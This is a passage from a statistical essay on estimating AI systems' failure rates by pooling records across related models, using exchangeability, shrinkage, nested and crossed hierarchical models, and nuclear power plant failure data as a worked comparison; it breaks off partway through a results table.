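The models also make different predictions. Given the record with six failures in a row, the Markov chain gives a 0.7% chance of failure after a success and a 75% chance after a failure. The exchangeable model gives a 2.3% chance that the next trial fails and, if it does, a 2.6% chance that the one after it fails too. Someone who used the exchangeable model to decide whether to retry a failed task would greatly underestimate the chance of a second failure.

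An assessor who had given the Markov chain a probability of 1 in 1,000 would now favour it by about 40,000 to 1. But this assessor never judged the trials strictly exchangeable, because their overall probability for a sequence of results always depended slightly on the order. An assessor who did judge them strictly exchangeable would have given the Markov chain a probability of zero, which Bayes's rule cannot raise whatever the data.

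Lindley's solution is to treat every model as part of a larger one. Ideally, a person would have one model that covered everything, and exchangeability would hold only under certain conditions within it. Since nobody has such a model, he allows some hindsight. A person who expected an exchangeable sequence and sees a few long runs may look for reasons the outcomes would depend on each other, then ask how probable a Markov chain would have seemed beforehand. If the person can find no reason, as when the 1s in a sequence fall only on prime-numbered trials, they should accept that something extraordinary has happened.

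In *De Finetti's Gambit*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) doubts that exchangeability is a rational ideal. He points out that a coin that has strictly alternated between heads and tails for 16 tosses seems likely to keep alternating, whereas exchangeability makes the order of past tosses irrelevant to predicting the next one. He still defends the assumption as a simplification for limited minds. Fifty tosses have more than 10¹⁵ possible outcomes, too many for anyone to store a probability for each, but a beta distribution requires only two numbers.

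Practitioners tend to treat exchangeability as a simplification that they will drop if it fits badly. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, argues that science needs two kinds of inference, which he calls estimation (working within a model) and criticism (judging whether the model is any good). An analyst doing criticism might calculate the 3-in-10-billion chance, abandon exchangeability and only then look for a replacement. This departs from the strict view, because the analyst's new probabilities do not follow from the old ones by Bayes's rule. Hill (1988), in *A Theory of Bayesian Data Analysis*, notes that analysts mostly do such work after the data arrive, partly because they have limited time to think things through in advance.

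Every long record has some strange feature, so an analyst who searches for one after seeing the data may reject exchangeability when it is a good assumption. That risk still seems better than never checking, since an analyst who is wrongly certain that the order of failures doesn't matter will stay wrong however many trials they see. The larger problem is that checking works much better for trials than for systems. Three hundred trials can reveal a cluster of failures, but three systems give only three failure rates, which show almost no pattern to check.

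The philosopher Donald Gillies thinks examples of dependence undermine de Finetti's whole programme. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies (2000) accepts that some probabilities are subjective, but says that others look entirely objective, such as the chance that a balanced die lands on five or that a uranium isotope decays within a year. Frank Ramsey, who developed the subjective theory independently of de Finetti, allowed for two concepts of probability, but de Finetti wanted only one and used exchangeability to explain why some probabilities seem objective. Gillies objects that exchangeability is a safe assumption only when the trials really are independent. People would then need the idea of objective independence before deciding whether to assume exchangeability, so exchangeability cannot replace that idea.

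A follower of de Finetti can answer that the assessor needs only an opinion about whether order matters, not a theory of objective chance. Schwarz adds that people who believe in objective chances must themselves explain why outcomes should reveal anything about a separate, unobservable fact. For pooling, Gillies's criticism is persuasive even if de Finetti was right about what probability is. An opinion that order or labels do not matter can be coherent and still lead to bad forecasts, and the best reasons for holding it come from knowing how the systems work.

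### Shrinkage without exchangeability

Another defence of pooling does not require judging the systems to be similar. In the 1950s, the statistician Charles Stein showed that shrinkage can reduce total error even when the quantities being estimated are unrelated, and he and Willard James gave an explicit formula in 1961. Saunders mentions this defence but sets it aside because it justifies hierarchical models by their results and leaves open what they represent.

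The standard version of the theorem has these conditions:

- There are at least three unknown quantities, θ₁, …, θₖ.
- Each has one measurement, xᵢ, with an independent, normally distributed error of known variance σ², the same for all.
- The measure of success is the sum of the squared errors over all k estimates.

Choose any fixed guess g before seeing the data, and estimate each quantity by

g + [1 − (k − 2)σ² / Σⱼ(xⱼ − g)²] (xᵢ − g).

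The expected total squared error is then lower than that of the measurements themselves, whatever the true values are. The quantities can be unrelated, such as the weight of a butterfly, the size of an oyster and the temperature of a star.

The method works because random errors spread the measurements out. On average, Σ(xᵢ − g)² exceeds the corresponding sum for the true values by kσ², so pulling the measurements towards g corrects some of the excess. Statisticians call the result a paradox, but Gelman points out that unrelated quantities will usually differ greatly, so there will be little shrinkage. For example, if ten measurements each lie 30σ from g, the formula pulls them in by less than 0.1%, so the guaranteed benefit is tiny.

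Model A does not meet the conditions, because counts of rare failures are not normally distributed and their variance depends on the unknown failure rate. The guarantee for three quantities also holds only when the estimates are shrunk towards a guess fixed in advance, since shrinking them towards the group's own average requires at least four. And squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, whereas someone deciding whether to release a model should worry more about underestimating its failure rate.

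Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the total expected squared error. Suppose nine of ten systems have a true value of g and the tenth has a true value of g + 4σ. The expected squared errors, in units of σ², are as follows.

| | Own measurement alone | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine typical systems | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The unusual system | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Total for all ten | 10.0 | 7.2 |

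Shrinkage cuts the total error by more than a quarter but nearly triples the error for the unusual system. If the values are failure rates, the unusual system is the most dangerous of the ten, and shrinkage tends to make it look safer than it is. Pooling nuclear records also made the estimates for some plants less accurate. A's testers need to know how A differs from the other systems to judge whether it is more like the nine or the tenth, and Stein's theorem does not use that information.

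## Covariates and nested groups of systems

Covariates are features of a system or its conditions that may be relevant to failure, and they bring known differences between systems into the calculation. In 1938 de Finetti handled such differences by sorting trials into types and judging only trials of the same type exchangeable. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) quotes his example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, all the tosses can be treated as one exchangeable sequence. If they are completely different, the tosses form two separate sequences, and tosses of one coin don't affect predictions about the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one coin still affect predictions about the other, but less directly. De Finetti's types could also be tosses of one coin by different people or at different temperatures,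 so a type can be a system, a user or a set of conditions.

### Partial exchangeability

Suppose there are M systems, and system j fails kⱼ times in nⱼ trials. The trials are partially exchangeable in de Finetti's sense if reordering the trials within any one system leaves the probability of the record unchanged, though moving results between systems may change it. The probability of a record then depends only on the M failure counts. For three systems with ten trials each, specifying all the probabilities takes 1,330 numbers, compared with 30 if all the trials were exchangeable with one another.

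De Finetti's theorem extends to this case. If each system's trials could continue without end, the probability of a record is

∫ ∏ⱼ θⱼ^kⱼ (1 − θⱼ)^(nⱼ − kⱼ) dμ(θ₁, …, θ_M),

where μ is now a joint distribution over all the failure rates. The three coin cases correspond to three kinds of μ. If μ allows only equal rates, the result is complete pooling. If the rates are independent under μ, there is no pooling, and any weaker dependence gives partial pooling. As with a single system, the analyst has to supply μ.

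Fortini and Petrone show that other systems' records become irrelevant only in the limit as a system's own record grows. Until then, using those records never increases the expected squared error of a forecast and usually reduces it. But this expectation is calculated from the analyst's own μ, so using those records can still increase the actual error if μ links the wrong systems.

In 1980 Diaconis and Freedman used the name "partial exchangeability" for a different property, one of a single sequence. In their sense, two records must be equally probable if they begin with the same outcome and contain the same number of each kind of transition. If 1 denotes a failure and 0 a success, the records 00110 and 01100 meet this condition, because each contains the transitions 00, 01, 11 and 10 once. The record 01010 also has two failures but may have a different probability. If such a sequence is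 certain to keep returning to its starting outcome, it is a mixture of Markov chains, the model that fitted the run of six failures well. *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (2024) resolves the case in which a process visits each state only finitely often. The two meanings are related because, as Fortini and Petrone explain, one can treat trials that follow a success and trials that follow a failure as two of de Finetti's types.

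### Conditional exchangeability

Bernardo gives an example in which people's physiological responses to a drug are measured at several doses, in men and women of several ethnic groups. Few analysts would judge all the measurements exchangeable, but that judgment is often reasonable within one combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. The measurements are then conditionally exchangeable, meaning exchangeable once the covariates are taken into account. The groups' average responses can also be exchangeable, like the failure rates of several systems.

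The groups' averages stop being exchangeable when a covariate distinguishes them. Fortini and Petrone imagine hospitals that give patients the same cancer treatment, so that the hospitals' labels carry no information. If the hospitals give different doses, the labels matter, and the prior should make two success rates similar when the doses are close. A simple way to do this is

log θⱼ = a + βzⱼ + εⱼ,

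where zⱼ is the dose at hospital j, β is the effect of dose, and only the leftover differences εⱼ need to be exchangeable.

*Local Exchangeability* (2019) points out that partial exchangeability does not require observations with nearby covariate values to have similar distributions. If each dose is its own type, results at 10 mg need not be any more relevant to 11 mg than to 100 mg, so the analyst has to add the assumption that the distribution changes smoothly with dose.

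### When the safer system depends on the covariate

Suppose two AI agents, D and E, have each done 1,000 tasks for a customer who mostly gives the hard ones to E.

| Tasks | Failures of D | Failures of E |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 18 in 900 (2%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| Hard | 12 in 100 (12%) | 72 in 900 (8%) |
| All | 30 in 1,000 (3%) | 73 in 1,000 (7.3%) |

E is safer than D on both routine and hard tasks, but D looks safer overall because most of E's tasks were hard, and both agents fail more often on hard tasks. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

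*The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979; published as a journal article in 1981) uses a medical example of the same kind. Of 40 treated patients, 50% recover, compared with 40% of 40 untreated patients. Yet among men and women separately, the recovery rate is 10 percentage points lower with treatment. Three quarters of the treated patients are men, who recover more often than women with or without treatment.

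They argue that the purpose of inference is to use data to learn about a new case, so the analyst should first ask which past cases the new one resembles. For a patient of unknown sex, they weight the results for men and women by the chance that this patient is male or female, rather than by the share of each sex among those treated. Similarly, a new customer who expects equal numbers of routine and hard tasks can give each agent's failure rates on the two kinds of task equal weight. D's expected failure rate is then 7% and E's is 4.5%, so the customer should choose E.

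The same counts can support the opposite choice. In Lindley and Novick's second example, the treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and sex becomes height. White plants yield less than black ones at each height but more overall, because the white variety tends to grow tall. A farmer who chooses a variety also gets the height that comes with it, so the choice depends on the overall yields.

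Suppose both agents received the same mix of tasks, and the first row of the table records runs in which the agent checked its work, while the second records runs in which it did not. D then fails less often because it checks its work in 90% of runs and E in only 10%. Anyone who deploys D also gets that behavior, so the overall rates of 3% and 7.3% are the right ones to compare. Adjusting for checking would remove the main reason D is safer from the comparison.

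Lindley and Novick argue that this does not violate the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. The principle says that someone who would prefer one option whether or not a condition held should also prefer it without knowing if the condition holds. They answer that it does not apply when the choice itself affects the condition. Here the condition is whether the agent has checked its work, which can be known only after an agent has been chosen.

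### Why the data do not choose the covariate

Since the counts are identical in both versions, the table alone cannot show which is true. Lindley and Novick conclude that a data set has no unique analysis, because two new cases may be connected to it in different ways. They suggest adjusting for factors that exist before the treatment is chosen, such as sex, but not for those that the treatment influences, such as a plant's height. They recommend causality and the order of events as guides, though they decline to build on the idea of a cause, which they consider badly defined.

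The computer scientist Judea Pearl objected that probability theory alone is inadequate for this task. Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020), in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, reply that Lindley and Novick never tried to provide a complete theory of causation, but accept that an analyst often has to decide which covariates are sufficient from prior information alone. Pearl seems right that the decision needs more than probability theory. Exchangeability lets the analyst state precisely that task difficulty matters and checking should be left out, but the reason for that judgment is an understanding of what influences what.

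Saarela and colleagues also distinguish prediction from causal inference. Judging trials exchangeable within each group is enough to predict another case from the same group. Predicting what would happen if a developer changed a system's training also requires judging that the changed and unchanged systems are comparable in other respects. An analyst may therefore be able to predict a fine-tuned model's failures well from those of other fine-tuned models without having shown that fine-tuning caused them.

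Adjusting for one factor does not rule out another reversal. Lindley and Novick point out that dividing their patients again, into rural and urban, could make the treatment look better in all four groups. Random assignment helps because people can then reasonably judge that the choice of treatment is unrelated to any other factor. For AI systems, testers can go further and give every system the same tasks. Incident records from ordinary use have neither safeguard, because customers choose which system gets which work.

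Part of a record may apply to a new setting when the rest does not. In another of Lindley and Novick's examples, a test is positive for 16 of 20 people with a disease and 24 of 80 without it, so 40% of those who test positive have the disease. In a second city, the test may be just as accurate but the disease rarer. If only 5% of people there have the disease, about 12% of those who test positive have it. Similarly, a model's failure rate on malicious prompts may carry over to a new deployment even if the share of malicious prompts does not.

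A covariate can also be too imprecise to make systems comparable. Lindley and Novick consider students who take a test before being taught by one of two methods. A student in a strong class probably has more ability than a student with the same score in a weak class, so students with equal scores are not exchangeable. They might be exchangeable given their true ability, which nobody has measured.

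Safety benchmarks raise the same difficulty. Suppose two models both score 80, but one comes from a family that averages 95 and the other from a family that averages 60. Suppose also that the benchmark has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in scores within a family reflects real differences. The best estimate of a model's true score then gives 80% of the weight to its own score and 20% to its family's average, so the estimates are 83 and 76. Matching models on their scores would hide this difference, so an analyst who uses the score as a covariate still needs to record the family.

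### A nested model of AI systems

For AI systems, a family tree is a natural way to record such groups. Each system belongs to a set of base weights, and each set of base weights belongs to a developer. If λ is a system's failure rate, a nested model can be written as

log λ = m + d + b + f.

Here m is the average log rate over all systems, d is the effect of the developer, b that of the base weights and f that of fine-tuning. Logarithms are natural and keep the rates positive. The four terms are independent and normally distributed, and d, b and f average zero. The variances below are only illustrative:

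| Source of uncertainty or variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The overall mean, m | 0.5 |
| Developer, d | 0.5 |
| Base weights, b | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning, f | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 |

The correlation between two systems' log rates is the variance of the terms they share, divided by the total variance. Systems with the same base weights share everything except f, so their correlation is 2.0/2.5 = 0.8. Systems that share a developer but not base weights have a correlation of 1.0/2.5 = 0.4. Systems from different developers still share the uncertainty about m, so their correlation is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2.

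Suppose a related system's failure rate turns out to be ten times its expected median. In this model, if one log rate is higher than expected by some amount, the expected value of the other rises by that amount times the correlation ρ, so the median for the system of interest is multiplied by 10^ρ.

| What the two systems share | Correlation | Factor by which the median rises | 95% range for the rate, as a multiple of the old median |
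|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.0 to 41 |
| Developer only | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.15 to 43 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.08 to 33 |

Before the failure was known, the range was 0.05 to 22 times the median. The upper limit rises to just over 40 whether the failing system shares the base weights or only the developer, because weaker evidence moves the median less but leaves more uncertainty around it. A failure in a more distantly related system may therefore affect a release rule based on an upper limit almost as much as a failure in a closely related one.

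How systems are related matters more as evidence accumulates. If a second system with the same base weights is also at ten times its expected rate, the factor rises only from 6.3 to 7.7, because both systems mostly provide evidence about the same base weights. Raising the median by a factor of 6.3 would take six such systems if they came from the same developer but each had different base weights, and sixteen if each came from a different developer.

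These factors are correct only if the related system's rate is known exactly, which is never true after a short test. In the opening example, B and C each failed 3 of 300 trials, and A, which has the same base weights, failed none. Suppose A's testers had expected a median rate of 0.1% for any such model. Under the nested model, A's own trials put its rate below about 0.3% with 95% probability, and including B and C raises that limit to about 0.8%. Both limits are below the 0.99% that A's trials gave with a uniform prior, because the assumed median of 0.1% lowers them. Testers can claim either limit only if they can justify that median.

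### How the variances change the answer

The testers could not tell whether B's failures came from the base weights or from B's own fine-tuning. The nested model expresses this uncertainty through the variance due to fine-tuning. The table shows the factors for three values of that variance, with the other variances unchanged.

| Variance due to fine-tuning | Same base weights | Same developer only | Neither |
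|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

If fine-tuning hardly changes failure rates, B's result applies almost fully to A. Even if the effect of fine-tuning is four times as variable as first assumed, A's median still triples.

If the variance due to base weights rises from 1.0 to 4.0, the factor for systems with the same base weights rises from 6.3 to 8.1, but the factor for systems that share only a developer falls from 2.5 to 1.5. An analyst who is unsure of this variance can't simply choose a high value to be cautious, because that would make failures in the developer's systems with other base weights look less relevant.

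An analyst could in principle estimate the variances from records of past systems, but the highest level of the hierarchy has few groups. Even if the analyst knew the exact effects of five developers, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between developers would run from about 0.4 to 8.3 times the estimate. The effects are never known exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Engineers have the same problem with expensive equipment. In *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis*, Das, Guttromson and Catanach (2024) study how power-grid components would respond to the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Their statistical model groups device models by brand, and brands by class of device. They note that when tests are few, the prior largely determines the result, so they build it from an expert's estimates. Their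 example uses 12 identical trip coils, the parts that open a circuit breaker. These coils give no information about how brands differ, so the model would depend on the expert's estimates for other brands.

One remedy is to repeat the analysis with other plausible assumptions. In *Posterior Belief Assessment*, Williamson and Goldstein (2015) argue that in a complex problem no single prior is likely to represent what an analyst really believes. A conventional sensitivity analysis shows how much the answer varies, but it provides no formal way to draw a conclusion from the different answers. They propose a method for combining the results without assuming that any one version is true. If A passes its release rule under some reasonable variances and fails under others, the people deciding should at least know that the data have not settled whether it passes.

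### Groups that cut across the tree

In a tree, systems can resemble each other only through common ancestors. But one evaluator may test models from several developers in the same environment, which matters for the cybersecurity tests of 2026. Developers may also train on the same public data, or on the outputs of the same teacher model, whose answers serve as training examples for other models. An analyst would then need to measure how similar the errors of different developers' models are.

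When groups are crossed, results can be arranged in a grid with a row for each system and a column for each test environment. The grid is row-column exchangeable if relabelling the rows or the columns would not change the probabilities. A theorem by David Aldous and Douglas Hoover covers such grids if they could be extended without end. As Fortini and Petrone describe it, each entry depends on an overall effect, a row effect, a column effect and an effect of its own. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) notes similar results for arrays with more dimensions, one of which could be the type of task. The theorem does not require the effects to combine by addition, so a model that adds them makes a further assumption.

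Suppose the test environment adds a term with variance 1.0 to the log rate, making the total 3.5. If another system turns out to have ten times its expected rate, the median for the system of interest rises by these factors:

| What the two systems share | Same environment | Different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Developer only | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 2.7 | 1.4 |

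A failure by an unrelated developer's model in the same environment is now stronger evidence than a failure by the same developer's model elsewhere. But it is evidence about the rate in that environment. If B fails in a test, A's expected rate rises by a factor of 7.2 in the same test and by a factor of 3.7 in ordinary use, a different environment.

Leaving out the crossed term can make a few failures look like a general problem. Suppose five developers' models all fail at ten times their expected rates in one badly built environment. Under the original tree, these results count as five nearly separate pieces of evidence and multiply the median for a sixth developer's model by 3.6. With the environment included, the factor for that model in ordinary use is only 1.8. A shared teacher model has a similar effect. However, a model trained on the outputs of several teachers belongs partly to several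 groups, so the analyst must decide how much weight each teacher gets.

### Successive versions

Neither a tree nor crossed groups represent the order of the systems. Suppose a developer's last three models failed 0.8%, 0.4% and 0.2% of the time, in that order. A statistical method that treats them as exchangeable will pull the forecast for the next model towards their average of roughly 0.4%. If the halving continues, the next rate will be 0.1%, so the forecast will be too high. If the rates had instead doubled from 0.2% to 0.8%, the average would be the same but continuing the trend would give 1.6%, so the forecast would make the next model look too safe.

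An analyst can include the version number as a covariate and treat only each version's departure from the trend as exchangeable. But with three versions, the analyst has to estimate a starting level, a slope and the size of the departures from very little data, so the estimated slope depends heavily on the prior. A new training recipe may also end the trend.

A weaker assumption is that neighbouring versions resemble each other more than distant ones. *Local Exchangeability* develops this idea by treating observations as independent draws from a distribution that can change with the covariate. For example, suppose the log rates of adjacent versions have a correlation of 0.8, the correlation falls by the same proportion with each further step, and the variances are equal. If the previous version's rate is ten times its expected median, the median for the current version rises by a factor of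 6.3. The factor is 4.4 for a version two releases back and 2.1 for one five releases back. Older failures therefore gradually lose relevance, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a cutoff date.

### The cost of another covariate

Grouping by an additional covariate makes the systems within each group more alike but leaves fewer of them. Suppose an analyst has records of 24 systems, six from each of four developers. Dividing each developer's systems equally among three sets of base weights leaves two per group, and separating two test environments leaves one. Any borrowing of information between systems then depends entirely on the assumptions that connect the groups.

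A regression or nested model uses the data more efficiently than analyzing each group separately, because the analyst estimates each covariate's effect from all the systems. This requires an assumption about how the effects combine, for example that a test environment multiplies every system's failure rate by the same factor. If a flaw in the environment affects only agents that can use the internet, that assumption is wrong, and correcting it requires another term and more data.

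Covariates chosen after a failure are easy to misuse. Suppose A, B and C have 20 recorded yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with failure and are as likely to be present as absent. The chance that at least one feature separates A from both B and C is 99.7%, so a developer that wants to dismiss B's and C's failures will almost certainly find a difference to cite. The difference is more credible if the developer named the feature as relevant before the failures occurred, or if tests show that changing the feature changes the failure rate.

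## Pooled failure records from nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers have pooled failure records across plants since at least the 1980s, and one group has compared the resulting estimates with the plants' performance in later years. These records show how partial pooling performs on real equipment, where the plants certainly differ and nobody knows the population distribution.

### Why plants borrow from each other

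A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a plant might have a serious accident by combining the failure rates of its pumps, valves, generators and other parts. Most of these parts seldom fail. *ZEDB Data Base* (Becker, Camarinopoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes a database of about 18,200 components from 21 plants in Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. By the end of 2013, these components had accumulated about 336,000 years of operation and 3,932 recorded failure events, or roughly one per 85 years of component operation. When the analysts grouped components of the same kind, a quarter of the groups had no failures and another 47% had fewer than ten.

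A single plant has far less data than the database. Generator transformers, for example, failed nine times at 15 plants, an average of less than one failure per plant. A plant with no failures would have an estimated failure rate of zero if only its own record were used, and every accident that requires such a failure would then have a probability of zero in the risk assessment.

Complete pooling avoids the zeros but can make the rates look more certain than they are. For the transformers, it gave a 90% range of 1.05 to 3.12 failures per million hours. Two of the 15 plants fell outside that range, and Becker and colleagues expected at most one. One extra plant is weak evidence of a real difference, but the hierarchical model they prefer gave a much wider range, 0.34 to 5.74, with almost the same average.

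### The gamma-Poisson estimate

Suppose a plant has x failures in T hours and its true failure rate is λ. The Poisson probability of this record is (λT)ˣ e^(−λT) / x!. Suppose also that the rates of all plants follow a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, whose density at λ is

bᵃ λᵃ⁻¹ e^(−bλ) / Γ(a).

The mean of this population is a/b and its variance is a/b². The gamma function Γ(a) only makes the total probability equal 1. Bayes's rule multiplies the two expressions, and the factors that contain λ are

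λ^(a + x − 1) e^(−(b + T)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, with parameters a + x and b + T. Its mean is the estimate of the plant's rate:

(a + x)/(b + T) = [T/(b + T)] × (x/T) + [b/(b + T)] × (a/b).

The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the plant's own rate, x/T, and the population mean, a/b. Using the population distribution has the same effect as adding b hours of operation and a failures to the plant's record. If the plant has run for b hours, its own rate and the population mean get equal weight. For a given mean, a larger b means that the plants' rates differ less, so each plant's estimate depends more on data from the others.

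An analyst still needs values for a and b. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh (1986), in *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates*, give a quick method called moment matching. If all plants had the same rate, their failure counts would still vary by chance, with a variance equal to the mean because the counts are Poisson. Any variance beyond that estimates how much the true rates differ. Methods that estimate the population from the data and then treat it as known are called empirical Bayes.

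### Twelve German plants

*Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2003) includes a test set from the German database project. The 12 plants in the set, with 24,000 hours each, had 7, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0 failures.

The mean count is 1.5 and the variance is 4.09, which exceeds the mean by 2.59. Moment matching gives a = 1.5²/2.59 ≈ 0.87 and b = 24,000 × 1.5/2.59 ≈ 13,900 hours. Each plant's record gets a weight of 24,000/37,900, or 63%. The rates below are in failures per 10,000 hours, and the population mean is 0.63.

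| Failures in 24,000 hours | Number of plants | Own rate | Estimate with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2.92 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.23 |

Pooling raises the estimated rate for a failure-free plant from zero to 0.23 failures per 10,000 hours. It also lowers that plant's 95% upper limit from 1.25 to 0.72, because the other plants' records make a high rate less plausible. For the worst plant, the upper limit falls from 5.5 to 3.4. If that plant's true rate is 2.9, the pooled estimate is 29% too low.

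The worst plant also strongly affects the fitted population distribution. Among the other 11 plants, the mean count is 1.0 and the variance is 1.2, hardly more than chance would produce. Fitting the distribution to those 11 plants alone gives a = 5 and b = 120,000 hours. The estimate for the worst plant then drops to (5 + 7)/(120,000 + 24,000), or 0.83 per 10,000 hours, less than a third of its own rate.

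Leaving the worst plant out of the fit avoids using its seven failures twice, once to estimate the population and again as the plant's own record. Becker and colleagues explain that the German database does this by building each plant's prior from the other plants only. For a failure-free plant, the change raises the estimate only from 0.23 to 0.26. For the worst plant, the result depends almost entirely on a variance that cannot be estimated well from 11 short records. A full hierarchical model handles this better than moment matching because it averages over many possible values of a and b instead of choosing one pair.

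### What the two-stage model assumes

Nuclear analysts call the hierarchical model a two-stage Bayesian model. Bunea and colleagues set out the two conditional independence assumptions behind it, where φ again stands for the unknown features of the population:

- Given φ, a plant's failure rate is independent of the other plants' rates and failures.
- Given its own failure rate, a plant's failures are independent of φ and of the other plants' rates and failures.

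Together, the assumptions mean that other plants provide evidence about the plant of interest only by providing evidence about the population. If the plant of interest is number 0 and the others are numbered 1 to n, the probability distribution for its rate is proportional to

p(x₀ | λ₀) ∫ p(λ₀ | φ) [∏ᵢ ∫ p(xᵢ | λᵢ) p(λᵢ | φ) dλᵢ] p(φ) dφ,

where the product covers plants 1 to n. The plant's own failures, x₀, appear only once.

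Bunea and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable, but exceptions are easy to imagine. Two plants might buy pumps from the same faulty batch, which would make their failure rates more alike than those of other plants. This violates the assumption about rates unless the model includes the supplier as a covariate. Engineers might also hear of a failure at one plant and replace the same part at another. Failures at the first plant would then reduce failures at the second, which violates the assumption about failures.

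In papers from 1997 onwards, Hofer argued that two-stage models rest on a "wrong chance mechanism" and proposed an alternative. Bunea and colleagues replied, it seems correctly, that the alternative treats the plants' rates as unconditionally independent at one step and as independent given φ at another. Both assumptions can hold only if the rates do not depend on φ, in which case other plants' records would be irrelevant and there would be no reason to pool them.

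### How much the hyperprior matters

More hours of operation do not remove the need for a hyperprior. If all 12 plants ran forever, analysts would learn each plant's rate exactly but would still have only 12 draws from the population. Bunea and colleagues conclude that with about ten plants, the data never outweigh the hyperprior.

Analysts also can't easily avoid the problem by choosing an uninformative hyperprior. Many such hyperpriors are improper, meaning that their total probability is infinite, and Bunea and colleagues warn that they may remain improper after the data are included. In the gamma model, this problem comes from a long ridge of values of a and b that fit almost equally well. If a and b grow in proportion, the mean stays the same while the population narrows towards a single rate. The German record is only about 18 times as probable under a population with a = 0.87 and b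 = 13,900 as under a single common rate. The likelihood therefore never falls close to zero along the ridge, and the analyst has to cut off the range somewhere.

The choice of cutoff affects the answer. Bunea and colleagues let b run from 50 to 5,000 hours, which excludes the 13,900 hours that moment matching gives. Their range gives each plant's own record a weight of at least 83%. The German database's software allowed b to reach about 232,000 hours. For the plant of interest, the 95% upper limit was 2.1 failures per 10,000 hours in their calculation and 1.3 in the German one. Bunea and colleagues also cite a 1995 review in which different cutoffs changed the median and the upper limit by up to a factor of five.

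Bunea and colleagues prefer a lognormal population, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a normal distribution. Its likelihood has a clear peak for the 12 plants, so any range that includes the peak gives nearly the same answer. But the peak disappears in their smallest data set, with three plants and one failure.

A companion paper, *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution* (Bunea, Cooke and colleagues, 2003), compares four methods on the same data. They are the gamma and lognormal models, an empirical Bayes method that Vaurio published in 1987, and a new model that divides the possible rates into four ranges and estimates the probability of each range. The table gives the median and the 95% upper limit for the plant of interest, in failures per 10,000 hours.

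| Method | 12 plants, 18 failures | 3 plants, 1 failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma population | 0.70 (limit 1.30) | 2.58 (limit 7.41) |
| Lognormal population | 0.59 (limit 1.44) | 0.62 (limit 3.40) |
| Vaurio's method | 0.68 (limit 1.73) | 2.19 (limit 7.64) |
| Four ranges of rates | 0.78 (limit 2.34) | 4.75 (limit 9.25) |

The medians differ by about a third with 12 plants, but with three plants the largest is more than seven times the smallest. Even analysts who agree on a lognormal population and on Jeffreys' rule, a standard way to choose an uninformative prior, can get different answers, because the result depends on which features of the population they apply the rule to. Four versions of the rule gave upper limits between 1.0 and 1.2 for the larger data set, but between 0.8 and 2.5 for the smaller one. Estimates pooled from the records of only three AI models would be similarly sensitive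 to the choice of prior.

### A plant with a good record among bad ones

The companion paper also tests a case that resembles model A's. Five plants each had five failures in 10,000 hours, and a sixth had none in the same time. Vaurio's method estimates the sixth plant's rate at 0.58 per 10,000 hours, and the model with four ranges gives 1.30. When the other plants have the good records and the sixth has five failures, the two estimates are nearly equal, at 4.9 and 5.0.

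Bunea and colleagues call Vaurio's method "non-conservative" in the first case because it gives the lower estimate for a plant whose neighbours do badly. They suggest that using the plant's own data twice may contribute to the lower estimate. His method also cannot handle a group of two plants or a group with no failures.

The sixth plant may really be better, so a lower estimate is not necessarily wrong. Moment matching, the method used for the 12 German plants, errs in the other direction when applied to these six. The six counts have a mean of 4.17 and exactly the same variance, so there is no excess variance and the method pools completely. It gives the failure-free plant a rate of 4.2 per 10,000 hours, higher than the 95% upper limit of 3.0 from its own record. Yet if all six plants had the same rate, there would be only about a 6% chance that one of them would have none of the 25 failures.

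The three estimates for this plant differ by a factor of seven, although each uses a recognized method and the same six records. A developer whose model has no recorded failures, when similar models have failed, could get a low or a high estimate by choosing the method, so it should choose the method before it sees the results.

The disagreement disappears as the plant operates longer. In another example from the companion paper, four plants have between 5 and 25 failures per 1,000 hours, and the plant of interest has none. If that plant has run for only 100 hours, including data from the other plants raises its estimate by 18%. The increase is 5% after 1,000 hours and negligible after 10,000.

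### The Idaho test

None of these comparisons shows which estimates are accurate, because nobody knows the plants' true failure rates. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), at Idaho National Laboratory, came closer to testing accuracy in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. They estimated failure rates at American plants from 1998 to 2000 records and compared them with the rates at the same plants from 2001 to 2015.

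The test covered accumulators, air handling units, chillers, motor-driven compressors and motor-driven pumps. All the failures were failures to keep running. Gribok and colleagues tried nine methods and measured each one's root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between the estimated and later rates.

| Result | Methods |
|---|---|
| Lowest error | A flexible empirical Bayes method that assumes no particular shape for the population; the James–Stein formula; the industry average |
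| Middle group | Three empirical Bayes methods that assume a gamma population; each plant's own record |
| Highest error | Two uninformative priors, each combined with the plant's own record |

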